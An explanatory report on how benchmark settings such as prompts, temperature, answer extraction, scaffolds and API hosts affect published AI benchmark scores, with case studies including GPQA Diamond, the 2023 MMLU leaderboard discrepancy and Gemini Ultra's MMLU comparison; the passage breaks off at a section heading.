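# Who controls benchmark prompts, scaffolds and re-implementations, and how those choices shape reported AI progress

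## What goes into a benchmark score, and who decides each part

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that people use to measure what an AI model can do and compare it with other models. The public usually sees the result as one percentage beside the model's name. Companies publish these percentages when they release a model, independent bodies collect them on leaderboards, and researchers, businesses and governments use the rise from one model to the next to judge how fast AI is progressing. But the percentage also depends on people's choices about how to test the model, such as how to word the question, which software to run the model in and which company's servers to access it through.

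### From a question to a published number

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. In October 2024 the AI company Anthropic released a new version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and reported that the model answered 65% of the questions correctly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests other companies' models, tested the same model on the same questions and got 55%, give or take three points. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings but cannot say which ones, because people who run benchmarks often do not report their prompt and temperature. Epoch publishes its own settings, so its 55% can serve as the example here.

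The task is a question with four possible answers, and it is the same for everyone. The evaluator wraps it in a prompt, the text that the model receives. Evaluators word this prompt differently. In its prompt, Epoch asks the model to reason step by step, gives no worked examples, and requires a last line with "Answer:" followed by a letter. Some evaluators also place a system prompt, a standing instruction, before the question, but Epoch leaves it empty.

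A language model produces text piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random. A sampling setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. Epoch keeps the default temperature of each model's API, the interface through which a program sends text to the model and receives the reply, so the company behind the API chooses this setting. That company also runs the model on its own machines. A scoring program then looks for the "Answer:" line in the reply and gives no points if the format is wrong, even if the reasoning reached the right option. Epoch repeated this process 16 times and published the mean score.

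GPQA Diamond needs nothing more, because the model replies only once. Other benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 real bug reports and similar issues from Python projects, and the model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. This also requires an environment, usually a sealed container that holds the project's files, and a scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop, using the common alternative name "harness" for the scaffold. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the task, the list of tools and the history so far. It reads the model's output as a final answer, a tool request or a malformed string. It also carries out tool requests, handles errors,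 shortens the history as it grows, and ends the run after some number of steps. Somebody wrote a rule for each of these operations, but the published score is normally labelled only with the model's name.

### Four parties

Four parties make the choices. The benchmark owner created the benchmark and maintains its tasks and official rules. The evaluator runs the benchmark on a model. The developer trained the model, and the host serves it through an API. In the GPQA Diamond example, Epoch is the evaluator and Anthropic is the developer.

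Different kinds of organisation can fill these roles. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that the US standards institute opened to public comment in January 2026, counts deployers of AI systems, developers and third parties among the evaluators. When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), any company with suitable hardware can act as host, so an evaluator may have a dozen hosts to choose from.

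Software written by outsiders also affects a benchmark score. GPQA Diamond came with evaluation code, but practitioners no longer use it. They write a re-implementation (new code that runs the old benchmark), usually inside an evaluation framework, which is a library for running many benchmarks on many models. Epoch uses a framework called Inspect, with a lightly modified version of Inspect's GPQA code. Whoever wrote that code chose a default prompt, which an evaluator in a hurry will keep.

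### Setup and access

In a late 2025 post in its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI divided the variables behind a benchmark score into two groups. Benchmark setup covers how the evaluator runs the test: the prompts and sampling settings, the scaffold, the environment, and the scoring. Model access covers how the evaluator reaches the model: the API endpoint and the code that calls it, any aggregator (a service that passes requests on to many hosts), the host, and the deployment (the host's hardware and serving software).

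The post concludes that those who create, re-implement and run a benchmark control some variables, "such as the used prompts and scaffolds", but not others, especially those involving access through third-party APIs. An evaluator can choose which host to call, but not how that host has configured the model or whether it applies the settings in the request. Faults at hosts are common enough to spoil results.

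Other authors divide the setup differently. *HEPTABench* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, separates six factors: task, scaffolding, model, harness, tools and provider. (Its "harness" is what this report calls the scaffold, and its "scaffolding" is the instructions, formulae and data that a task supplies.) It counts sampling settings and reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers, as part of the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) groups access method, temperature, tools, token limits and hardware under "operational context". Sampling settings are hard to place because the evaluator sends a value but the host decides which values it supports. Epoch's division has the advantage of showing evaluators where to look for faults they did not cause.

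Many of these choices are never reported with the score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and sorted them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings needed to rerun the test. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and the limit on output length from 95.6%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none. These counts describe entries in a database built from leaderboards, framework logs and contributions, so a temperature that a developer gave only in a footnote may count as missing. Actual disclosure is probably somewhat better than these figures, but it would have to be much better to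 change the overall conclusion.

Their short list has no entry for the host or the endpoint, but *Every Eval Ever* (2026), the shared format from which they drew their data, records whether a result came through a hosted API or a local engine, and whether the developer or an independent party ran the test. There is only a looser judgement of how often published scores include such details. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a news report on Epoch's post, describes the variables in general as rarely disclosed.

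| Variable | Who normally controls it | Who can override it | Does the published score usually disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Benchmark owner | Evaluator, by leaving tasks out or using another version | The name, yes; version and omissions, not always |
| Prompt | Evaluator, or the author of the framework it uses | Owner, by fixing an official prompt | Often not, according to Epoch AI |
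| Sampling settings | Evaluator | Host, through defaults and caps | Rarely; see the counts by Reuel and colleagues |
| Reasoning effort | Evaluator, from the levels the developer offers | Host or aggregator, by failing to pass the setting on | On some leaderboards, in the name of the configuration |
| Scaffold | Evaluator | Owner, by prescribing one | Rarely, according to Zhang and colleagues |
| Environment and run limits | Owner | Evaluator or re-implementer, by rebuilding them | Run limits were missing from every agent result that Reuel and colleagues collected |
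| Scoring | Owner | Evaluator, by rewriting the answer parser or changing the grader | The type of score, yes; parser and grader, unevenly |
| Number of runs | Evaluator | Owner, through its rules for submission | Unevenly |
| API endpoint | Evaluator, from what the host offers | Host, by restricting features | Rarely |
| Aggregator | Evaluator | The aggregator's operator, through its own routing | Rarely |
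| Host | Evaluator for open-weight models; developer for closed ones | Owner of private tasks, who may rule out hosts it does not trust with them | Sometimes |
| Deployment | Host | Evaluator, only by running open weights itself | Rarely; the evaluator may not know it |

It can be unclear whether a benchmark's owner or the evaluator controls a variable, as with reasoning effort. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, labels such as "high" or "max" appear next to the models. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* explains that these labels refer to the scaffold's own effort setting for that run, not to a Terminal-Bench parameter, so "high" may well mean different things in different scaffolds.

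### Where the roles overlap

A developer that publishes a score for its own new model is both evaluator and host. It picks the prompt, the scaffold and the endpoint, it knows how it has deployed the model, and it can leave tasks out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. OpenAI is also a part owner of that benchmark. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how the company worked with SWE-bench's original authors to select the 500 problems and build new software for running them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics.

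Developers also test each other's models. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and gives OpenAI's figure for its own GPT-5.5 as 88.0. Anthropic's documentation for its own models reports 83 for GPT-5.5 in Anthropic's run and cites about 81 from a reproduction on a public leaderboard. Anthropic's two figures share a scaffold, while OpenAI's comes from a different setup. OpenAI benefits from a higher score for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic from a lower one, which is a reason to want the settings from both, but the difference doesn't prove that either cheated.

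Independent evaluators depend on other people's decisions too. The re-implementation documented in UK AI Security Institute's *SWE-bench* runs by default on container images that Epoch built, so one group may have written the tasks behind a "SWE-bench Verified" score, another the code that ran them and a third the containers. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch's own runs cover the 484 tasks that it could validate on its machines. Epoch also upgraded its scaffold significantly in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable.

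Developers and evaluators share control of some features by design. A long task can fill a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Compaction replaces the conversation so far with a summary so that the model can continue. A developer can build this into its API, and the evaluator then decides whether to use it. Menzo and colleagues list "context policy" under the harness and "context handling" among the ways providers differ, so the feature falls on both sides of Epoch's line. The two scores that one model received on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, depended on features of this kind.

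Benchmark owners may also forbid setups that developers recommend. SWE-bench keeps a "Bash Only" leaderboard on which every model uses the same small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with a command line as its only tool. A developer that advises customers to use its model inside its own coding product cannot use that product on this leaderboard. Evaluators do not always follow developers' advice either. OpenAI reports better SWE-bench results through its Responses API, but Epoch AI says it tests OpenAI models through another endpoint, Chat Completions.

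The model name attached to a score can be misleading, because another model may have done some of the work. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) uses 93 tasks to test whether agents can reproduce scientific work. When Anthropic's Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 refuses a task, the system hands it to another Anthropic model, Opus 5, and Opus's submission determines Fable's score on that task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol grades every submission and is also one of the models tested. Carro and colleagues advise against this arrangement because models tend to favour their own output, although *PAPERBENCHX* supplements the grader with some automatic checks.

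### Equal conditions or best performance

How strictly an evaluator should control all this depends on whether the score is meant to compare models under equal conditions or to show how well one model can do with the best setup anyone can give it. Zhang and colleagues write B(M, H) for the score of model M under scaffold H. To compare two models, the evaluator fixes H and compares B(M₁, H) with B(M₂, H). To find one model's best performance, the evaluator varies H, along with prompt and effort, and looks for the highest B(M, H). This search, called elicitation, can only give a lower bound on the model's best performance, because a better setup may exist that nobody tried.

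*Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, recommends that scoring criteria and graders always be the same for all models. It says that how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the goal, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. Epoch AI gives similar advice for agents, recommending a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models and a leading product such as Anthropic's Claude Code for finding the frontier of capability. SWE-bench serves both purposes with separate leaderboards, and its full leaderboard accepts any system.

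*SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, applies a strict version of equal conditions. It gave all 27 configurations the same 220 tasks, starting files, tool permissions and scoring rules, and ran each once rather than picking the best of several attempts. The same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two configurations.

Testing every model under the same conditions does not make the comparison neutral, however. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers, where changing only the scaffold changed the order of the models. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet under one scaffold and came last under another. The test used only 15 tasks for each combination, so the exact order is unreliable, but the argument does not depend on that order. A fixed scaffold produces a ranking for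 that scaffold, and its author may have designed it with one family of models in mind.

An evaluator who searches for the best setup by adjusting prompts until the score rises may be fitting the setup to those particular questions. NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to tune on one part of the tasks and report results from another part they have not looked at. The search also takes money and labour, and a developer will usually spend more of both on its own model than on a rival's.

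Many published comparisons fall between the two designs. *PAPERBENCHX* runs every model at its maximum reasoning setting, which suits a search for best performance. OpenAI's two models run in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's three in Claude Code, so these five use their own developers' scaffolds. The other five, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also run in Claude Code, a competitor's product. The ranking therefore can't show whether Kimi K3 would have done better in software built for it.

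## Re-implementing a question-and-answer benchmark: prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction

GPQA Diamond has fixed questions and needs no scaffold, but anyone re-implementing it still has to choose a prompt template, a system message, any worked examples, the sampling settings, the permitted tools, a method for extracting the answer from the reply, and the number of repeats.

### Four versions of GPQA Diamond

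Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond code in four public packages. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains one of them, lm-evaluation-harness. OpenAI published two, simple-evals and the code for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Groq, a company that serves models, publishes the fourth, openbench.

| Package | Instruction around the question | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
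| lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer, ends with "Let's think step by step" | None | 0 for models behind an API |
| simple-evals | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss | Puts the question first, then asks for the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
| openbench | As in simple-evals, without the request for step-by-step thinking | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

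No two packages agree, and OpenAI's own two differ in both wording and temperature.

**Template.** The request for step-by-step thinking used to matter a lot, because models usually do better when they write out their reasoning than when they answer at once. Reasoning models do this unprompted, so openbench's omission of the request probably has little effect on their scores. The template also sets the order of the answer options. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) cites earlier work on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where particular orders raised or lowered GPT-4's results on some subjects by up to 30%.

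In simple-evals, OpenAI gives a one-sentence system message to its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a long one to Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none to reasoning models. OpenAI could argue that this tests each model in roughly its normal working conditions, but an evaluator who wants every model to receive the same input would have to change the default.

**Worked examples.** An evaluator can place solved questions before the real one to show the model what an answer looks like. "5-shot" means five such examples and "zero-shot" means none. The four templates above contain none, since current chat models can follow a written instruction about format. Older models that only continued text needed the examples, and MMLU evaluations normally include five. The evaluator also has to choose their order and layout. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reviews earlier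 work in which formatting alone changed performance by up to 76 points on one collection of tasks. It also reviews work in which order mattered much less once the prompt held hundreds of examples.

At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, which makes repeated runs more alike, but the score can still depend on how the prompt is worded. *RCScore* (2025) tested models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond with instructions in different styles. At temperature zero, Llama 70B became less sensitive to style, while several smaller models became more sensitive.

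A benchmark's paper and its code can also specify different temperatures. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. The paper behind one of them, CyberMetric, specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the released script in effect uses zero. For Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in security, the two settings gave scores 40 points apart, and 274 of the 500 answers changed between right and wrong. Berriche and colleagues attribute most of the gap to whether the model followed the answer format.

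**Tools.** GPQA Diamond consists of text alone, but some evaluators let the model run code or search while it answers. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a small open model, tools raised the model's GPQA score from 73.0% to 75.0%, and its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 89.1% to 99.2%. The gain depends on how much calculation or looking-up the questions need. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5.5 scores 41.4% and GPT-5.5 Pro 57.2%. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same model with tools and parallel computation added, and objects that leaderboards list both as "GPT-5.5".

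**Answer extraction.** Most GPQA Diamond code finds the chosen letter in a reply using regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) prints five that its code tries in order on multiple-choice replies. The first matches the word "answer", then a colon or space, then any letter. As printed, it would extract "i" instead of "B" from "The answer is B". To guard against such errors, the code also sends each reply to a small model, GPT-4o mini, which returns only the letter and takes precedence over the patterns.

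The choice of pattern can determine almost the whole score. RedSage-Bench, another benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, comes with several scoring rules and no official one. On the same replies, Primus-Merged scores 0.3% if the reply must match the answer exactly and 80.0% if the reply only has to begin with the answer. The effect is smaller for most models. Berriche and colleagues found a median effect of 1.3 points across the eight models affected by differences between extractors.

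Averaging scores over repeated runs, as Epoch does, gives a more precise estimate of a model's accuracy on a single attempt. An evaluator can also grade only the model's most frequent answer across many attempts. This voting usually raises the score, so the two results need different labels.

### How large a difference chance can produce

Epoch tested gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort, using different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch says the differences are not statistically significant because the benchmark is so small, and that repeated runs of a single implementation vary about as much.

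A short calculation shows why. Suppose a model gets 77% of the 198 questions right in one run. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that percentage, is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.030,

or three points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, here 71% to 83%. If two settings each get one run and the evaluator treats the runs as unrelated, the errors combine to √(3.0² + 3.0²) ≈ 4.2 points, and a gap has to exceed about eight points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Six points is well short of that. It does not follow that prompts have no effect. A measured gap of six points, give or take eight, is compatible with no effect and also with a large one.

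The evaluator can measure the difference between the two settings more precisely, using the same data, by comparing them question by question. Part of the three-point error comes from which questions are in the set. A hard question is hard under both prompts, so this part largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining error comes from the questions on which the settings disagree.

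Say that one prompt gets 158 questions right and the other 146, a gap of six points. If they disagree on only 24 questions, with the first prompt right on 18 of these and the second on 6, the standard error of the gap is

√(24 − 12² / 198) / 198 ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 points instead of 4.2. The same six-point gap is now two and a half standard errors wide and probably real. If the prompts disagreed on 60 questions, the standard error would be 3.9 points and pairing would have gained almost nothing. Random variation in the model's answers adds to the disagreements, which is why an evaluator should also repeat each setting several times.

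Repeated runs do less to make a single published score more precise. Epoch's standard errors on GPQA Diamond stay at two to three points even with 16 runs, because they include the uncertainty from using only 198 of the many questions that could have been asked, which more runs do not reduce.

### The MMLU dispute of 2023

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences in evaluation code. The leaderboard used lm-evaluation-harness, while Meta had adapted the code of MMLU's creators at Berkeley. HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, had a third implementation of MMLU.

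All three gave the model five worked examples and a question, with small differences in the surrounding wording. They differed much more in how they obtained an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the Berkeley code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability. A model could therefore score a point even if it would have continued with some other word. HELM let the model generate text and checked whether it produced the right letter, so any other word counted as wrong.

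The lm-evaluation-harness code compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the text of the option. To do this it multiplied the probabilities of all the pieces in the answer, or rather added their logarithms:

log P(answer) = log P(piece 1) + log P(piece 2 | piece 1) + …

If the code scores each answer option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, every extra token lowers the total, so long options are at a disadvantage unless the code divides by length. An option can also score higher because it is a common phrase, whether or not it is correct.

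Hugging Face ran eight models through all three versions. Six of them show the pattern (scores in per cent):

| Model | Berkeley: probability of the letter | HELM: generated text | lm-evaluation-harness: probability of the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
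| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B came third under the first two methods and first under the last, which the leaderboard used. The method also changed the measured improvement from the smallest LLaMA to the largest, which was 28.5 points with the Berkeley code and 14.6 with lm-evaluation-harness. A reader of the leaderboard would therefore have seen about half as much progress from the same models.

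Hugging Face did not test the prompt wording and the scoring method separately. But the Berkeley and HELM prompts also differ slightly in wording, and their scores differ by at most 2.4 points, so the full-answer method probably causes most of the gap.

Volunteers then rewrote the MMLU code in lm-evaluation-harness to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. Stanford later set up a separate MMLU leaderboard that used standard prompts and made the raw replies public. According to *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), Stanford did this because developers' evaluation practices were inconsistent.

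Neither step settled which method is best. Hugging Face considered choosing the method with the highest average score, but thought that restricting the model to four letters might help weak models too much. For closed models the evaluator may have no choice, because some APIs do not reveal the probabilities. Where both methods are possible, the evaluator's choice can determine which model ranks higher. On RedSage-Bench, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 beats Google's Gemma 4 by 85.9% to 45.7% when answers are taken from generated text, but Gemma 4 wins by 86.6% to 59.2% when they are taken from probabilities.

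### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra with an MMLU score of 90.0%. Its public page showed this score beside 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4. Google labelled GPT-4's figure "5-shot" and added in a footnote that evaluations of earlier leading models "use different prompting techniques".

The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes the technique behind Ultra's figure. The model wrote 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed on an answer, that answer counted. Otherwise, the code discarded all 32 and used the model's most probable answer without written reasoning. Google used a separate set of questions to choose the threshold for agreement.

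Google also ran GPT-4 with this method, through OpenAI's API, and GPT-4's score rose to 87.29%, against Ultra's 90.04%. With five worked examples and no voting, GPT-4 led with 86.4%, as OpenAI reported, to Ultra's 83.7%. When both models gave their most probable answer, they were almost level, at 84.2% for GPT-4 and 84.0% for Ultra. MMLU has more than 14,000 questions, so the standard error is about 0.3 points and chance does not explain the reversal.

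Ultra therefore led GPT-4 when both used one method and trailed it when both used another, and it passed the human figure only with the more elaborate method. Voting over 32 chains without the fallback rule raised Ultra's score only to 85.0%, so most of its gain came from the rule that decided when to trust the vote. The Gemini report contains all these numbers, but Google's public page compared Ultra's score under its best method with GPT-4's score under the ordinary one. *Gemini 1.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out Ultra's weaker 5-shot score and says it would be good to have a product that used the 32-sample method, which was not available to ordinary users.

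Worked examples produced a similar reversal two years later. NVIDIA compared a development version of its Nemotron base model with Alibaba's Qwen3 on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU. Qwen3 led 82.4% to 78.7% in the usual format. NVIDIA then wrote five examples per subject with step-by-step solutions, and its model led 84.0% to 83.2%. NVIDIA had a reasonable argument for the change, since many science questions require working out, but the change raised its model's score by 5.3 points and Qwen3's by only 0.8.

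### Whether the prompt still matters for reasoning models

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models, one from each developer.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
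| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences between the developers' scores and Epoch's is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. For GPQA Diamond this is good evidence against large inflation, because the developers presumably did not all use Epoch's prompt and still got nearly the same scores. The test would normally miss inflation below about five points. Leaving out Mistral's figure, which came from a third party that the company endorsed, six of the seven scores that developers measured themselves are higher than Epoch's, and the seven are on average about one point higher.

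Epoch also included only the best model it had tested from each developer, which leaves out the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *VeRA* (2026) reports five-run averages for two of the models in the table, 81.9% for GPT-5 at high effort and 82.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each is about four points below the developer's figure.

NVIDIA tested the effect of prompts more directly by writing a set for each benchmark that varied the wording, the amount of instruction, the position of the question and the answer format. It ran every prompt eight times, averaged each prompt's scores and calculated the standard deviation of those averages. On GPQA, the standard deviation was 0.42 points for Nemotron 3 Nano, 0.59 for a Qwen3 reasoning model and 1.91 for gpt-oss-20b.

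Assuming NVIDIA used the 198-question set, chance alone could produce a spread of up to about 1.1 points in averages of eight runs. The first two models therefore show no detectable prompt effect, but gpt-oss-20b probably does. A standard deviation of 1.91 would put the best and worst of half a dozen prompts around five points apart, close to the six points in Epoch's gpt-oss test. The prompts may well have caused some of the spread that Epoch called "insignificant". NVIDIA had an interest in its own model looking stable, although Qwen3 was even more stable on two of the other three benchmarks.

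*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, presented at ICML 2026, finds larger effects. It reproduces MMLU, the materials-science test MatSciBench, and two benchmarks of science questions, ScienceQA and SceMQA. Changing the prompt moved accuracy by five to nine points, and the same change could help on one type of task and hurt on another. Removing tools lowered the MatSciBench score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 74% to 38%.

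The second result is hard to reconcile with *MatSciBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark. In that paper, o4-mini scores 71.2% as a "thinking" model, while the tool-assisted results are for models without extended thinking. If o4-mini had no tools in the original test, a lack of tools in the later test cannot by itself explain a fall to 38%. The mix of questions may have contributed, since o4-mini scored only 44.4% on the original questions with images. Tools can matter on problems that need long calculations, but this 36-point drop needs a fuller explanation before anyone relies on it.

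Two further studies suggest that the type of question matters as well as the type of model. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tried 17 prompts on undergraduate thermodynamics problems and got mean accuracies from 36% to 54%, while accuracy varied by about three points from run to run. Minimal prompts did about as well as several elaborate ones. *Brittlebench* (2026) made small changes to the input, such as altered words or irrelevant padding, and found that leading commercial models lost about as much accuracy as open-weight ones. But it ran GPT-5 in minimal thinking mode, so its GPT-5 result is weak evidence of how the model behaves at high effort.

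Prompt wording thus seems to change a reasoning model's score on GPQA Diamond by a few points at most when the model runs at high effort. There is no good reason to assume the same for models with little or no reasoning, or for questions that require tools or images.

### How a faulty re-implementation shows itself

A score below chance on a multiple-choice test nearly always means that the evaluator has measured formatting. A model that guesses on GPQA Diamond should get 25%, but Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for an early Mistral model. Both lost points because they often failed to put their answer in the required form.

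A fault can also make the score too high. The original code for one task in CTI-Bench, a threat-intelligence benchmark, drops unreadable replies from the total. Gemma 4 gave only two readable replies out of 1,000, both correct, so it scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 gives 0.2%. Berriche and colleagues then standardised the prompt and extraction and got 70.9%, which is presumably much closer to what the model can do.

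Reasoning models' answers are often cut off because older code allows only short replies. RedSage-Bench's official settings stop the model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break while still reasoning, so its answers came back empty. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before extraction, raised its score by 85.9 points. SecEval allows five tokens (pieces of text) for the answer, but Microsoft's Azure service requires a limit of at least 16 for GPT-5.4. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% because the extraction code found matching letters in the error messages. With 16 tokens it scored 81.4%. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch found that gpt-oss-120b requires over 32,000 tokens per reply. A limit that is slightly too low is harder to notice than a five-token limit because it cuts off only the longest replies, which are probably answers to the hardest questions.

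Evaluators also check new code by running a model with a known score. The MMLU dispute began when such a check failed, and Epoch says that repeatedly trying to replicate known scores is one of the main reasons evaluating open models takes so long. The check works best when the known score is reported with its settings, which are often missing. Berriche and colleagues looked for 72 settings across their eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone. If new code doesn't reproduce the known score, it may therefore have a bug or just use a different prompt. An evaluator who then adjusts the code until the scores match may have introduced a second error that offsets the first.

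Even a matching score proves little on a benchmark of 198 questions. If the extraction code misses the answers in ten replies, and those answers are right about as often as the rest, a score that should be 77% becomes 73%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evaluator can find this fault only by counting the replies with no extracted answer and reading some of them. Evaluators who store the raw replies can then fix the code and rescore the run without querying the model again.

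## What a scaffold does and how to choose one

Rescoring stored replies does not help when the fault is in the scaffold, because the scaffold affects what the model does next. If a tool returns a garbled file at the third step, the model responds to that file at the fourth, and only a new run can show what the model would have done with the correct file.

### The agent loop on one bug

Suppose a Python function turns text such as "-1:30" into a length of time, and a user reports that "-0:30" comes out as plus thirty minutes. An agent has to change the function so that it passes a set of hidden tests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works through a task like this, and most other scaffolds work similarly.

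1. The scaffold builds a context, which is the text the model will read. It contains standing instructions, a description of each tool and the bug report. Codex adds the current folder and a note on which files the agent may change.
2. The model replies with a request for an action, such as a search for the function's name. The model only writes text, so nothing has happened to the project yet.
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the context. It then sends the whole conversation to the model again, because the model remembers nothing between calls.
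4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. The model opens the file, notices that the code converts "-0" to the number 0 and so loses the sign, edits the line and runs a quick check. The context grows each time. Once it passes a set length, Codex compacts it through a special OpenAI endpoint, which returns a shorter version that is partly encrypted. Other scaffolds cut old results or ask the model for a summary.
5. A rule ends the run. Codex stops when the model sends a message without a tool request. The evaluator then runs the tests on the code as it stands.

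Any of these steps could make the agent fail the task. A summary might omit that "-0:30" still fails. The stopping rule is a less obvious risk. Bolin notes that the closing message may be a question to the user, who in a product answers it so the work can continue. If an agent asks during a benchmark whether it should also handle seconds, nobody answers, and its work is submitted as it stands.

### A formal definition

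Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, define a scaffold as three procedures, C, U and T. As long as T(sₜ) = 0, the scaffold repeats:

cₜ = C(sₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)

(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, which covers the history, files, any plan, the environment and the remaining budget. C selects the context cₜ, the part of the state that the model will see. The model then samples an action aₜ from π, its distribution of possible replies. U executes the action, collects the result oₜ and updates the state. T checks whether to stop. In the example, C determines whether the context still includes the file the model opened ten steps ago, U runs the search, and T ends the run when the model's reply contains no tool request.

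The model appears only in the middle line, so Wang and colleagues treat a score as a property of the model and scaffold together. When they swap scaffolds, they keep the tasks, model weights, serving software, context window and one-hour deadline the same. Prompts, tool formats, retry rules, output limits and sampling settings all change with the scaffold. An evaluator who moves a model from Claude Code to Codex may therefore change its temperature unintentionally.

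The definition allows U to do any amount of the work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes an extreme case from ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which agents download and clean trade records from an unreliable source. The original scaffold itself retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

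The researchers then left these decisions to the model and checked the submitted records against the true ones. Eight models now scored between 0 and 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. Better scoring alone had left the models tied, so the scaffold had been hiding real differences. Some of the zeros may reflect trouble with writing out a long list of records rather than bad decisions. Still, the paper sensibly treats a score as evidence of an ability only if the scaffold leaves the model every decision that makes up that ability. For example, a test whose scaffold automatically retries failed requests cannot show that a model recovers well from errors.

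### Four designs

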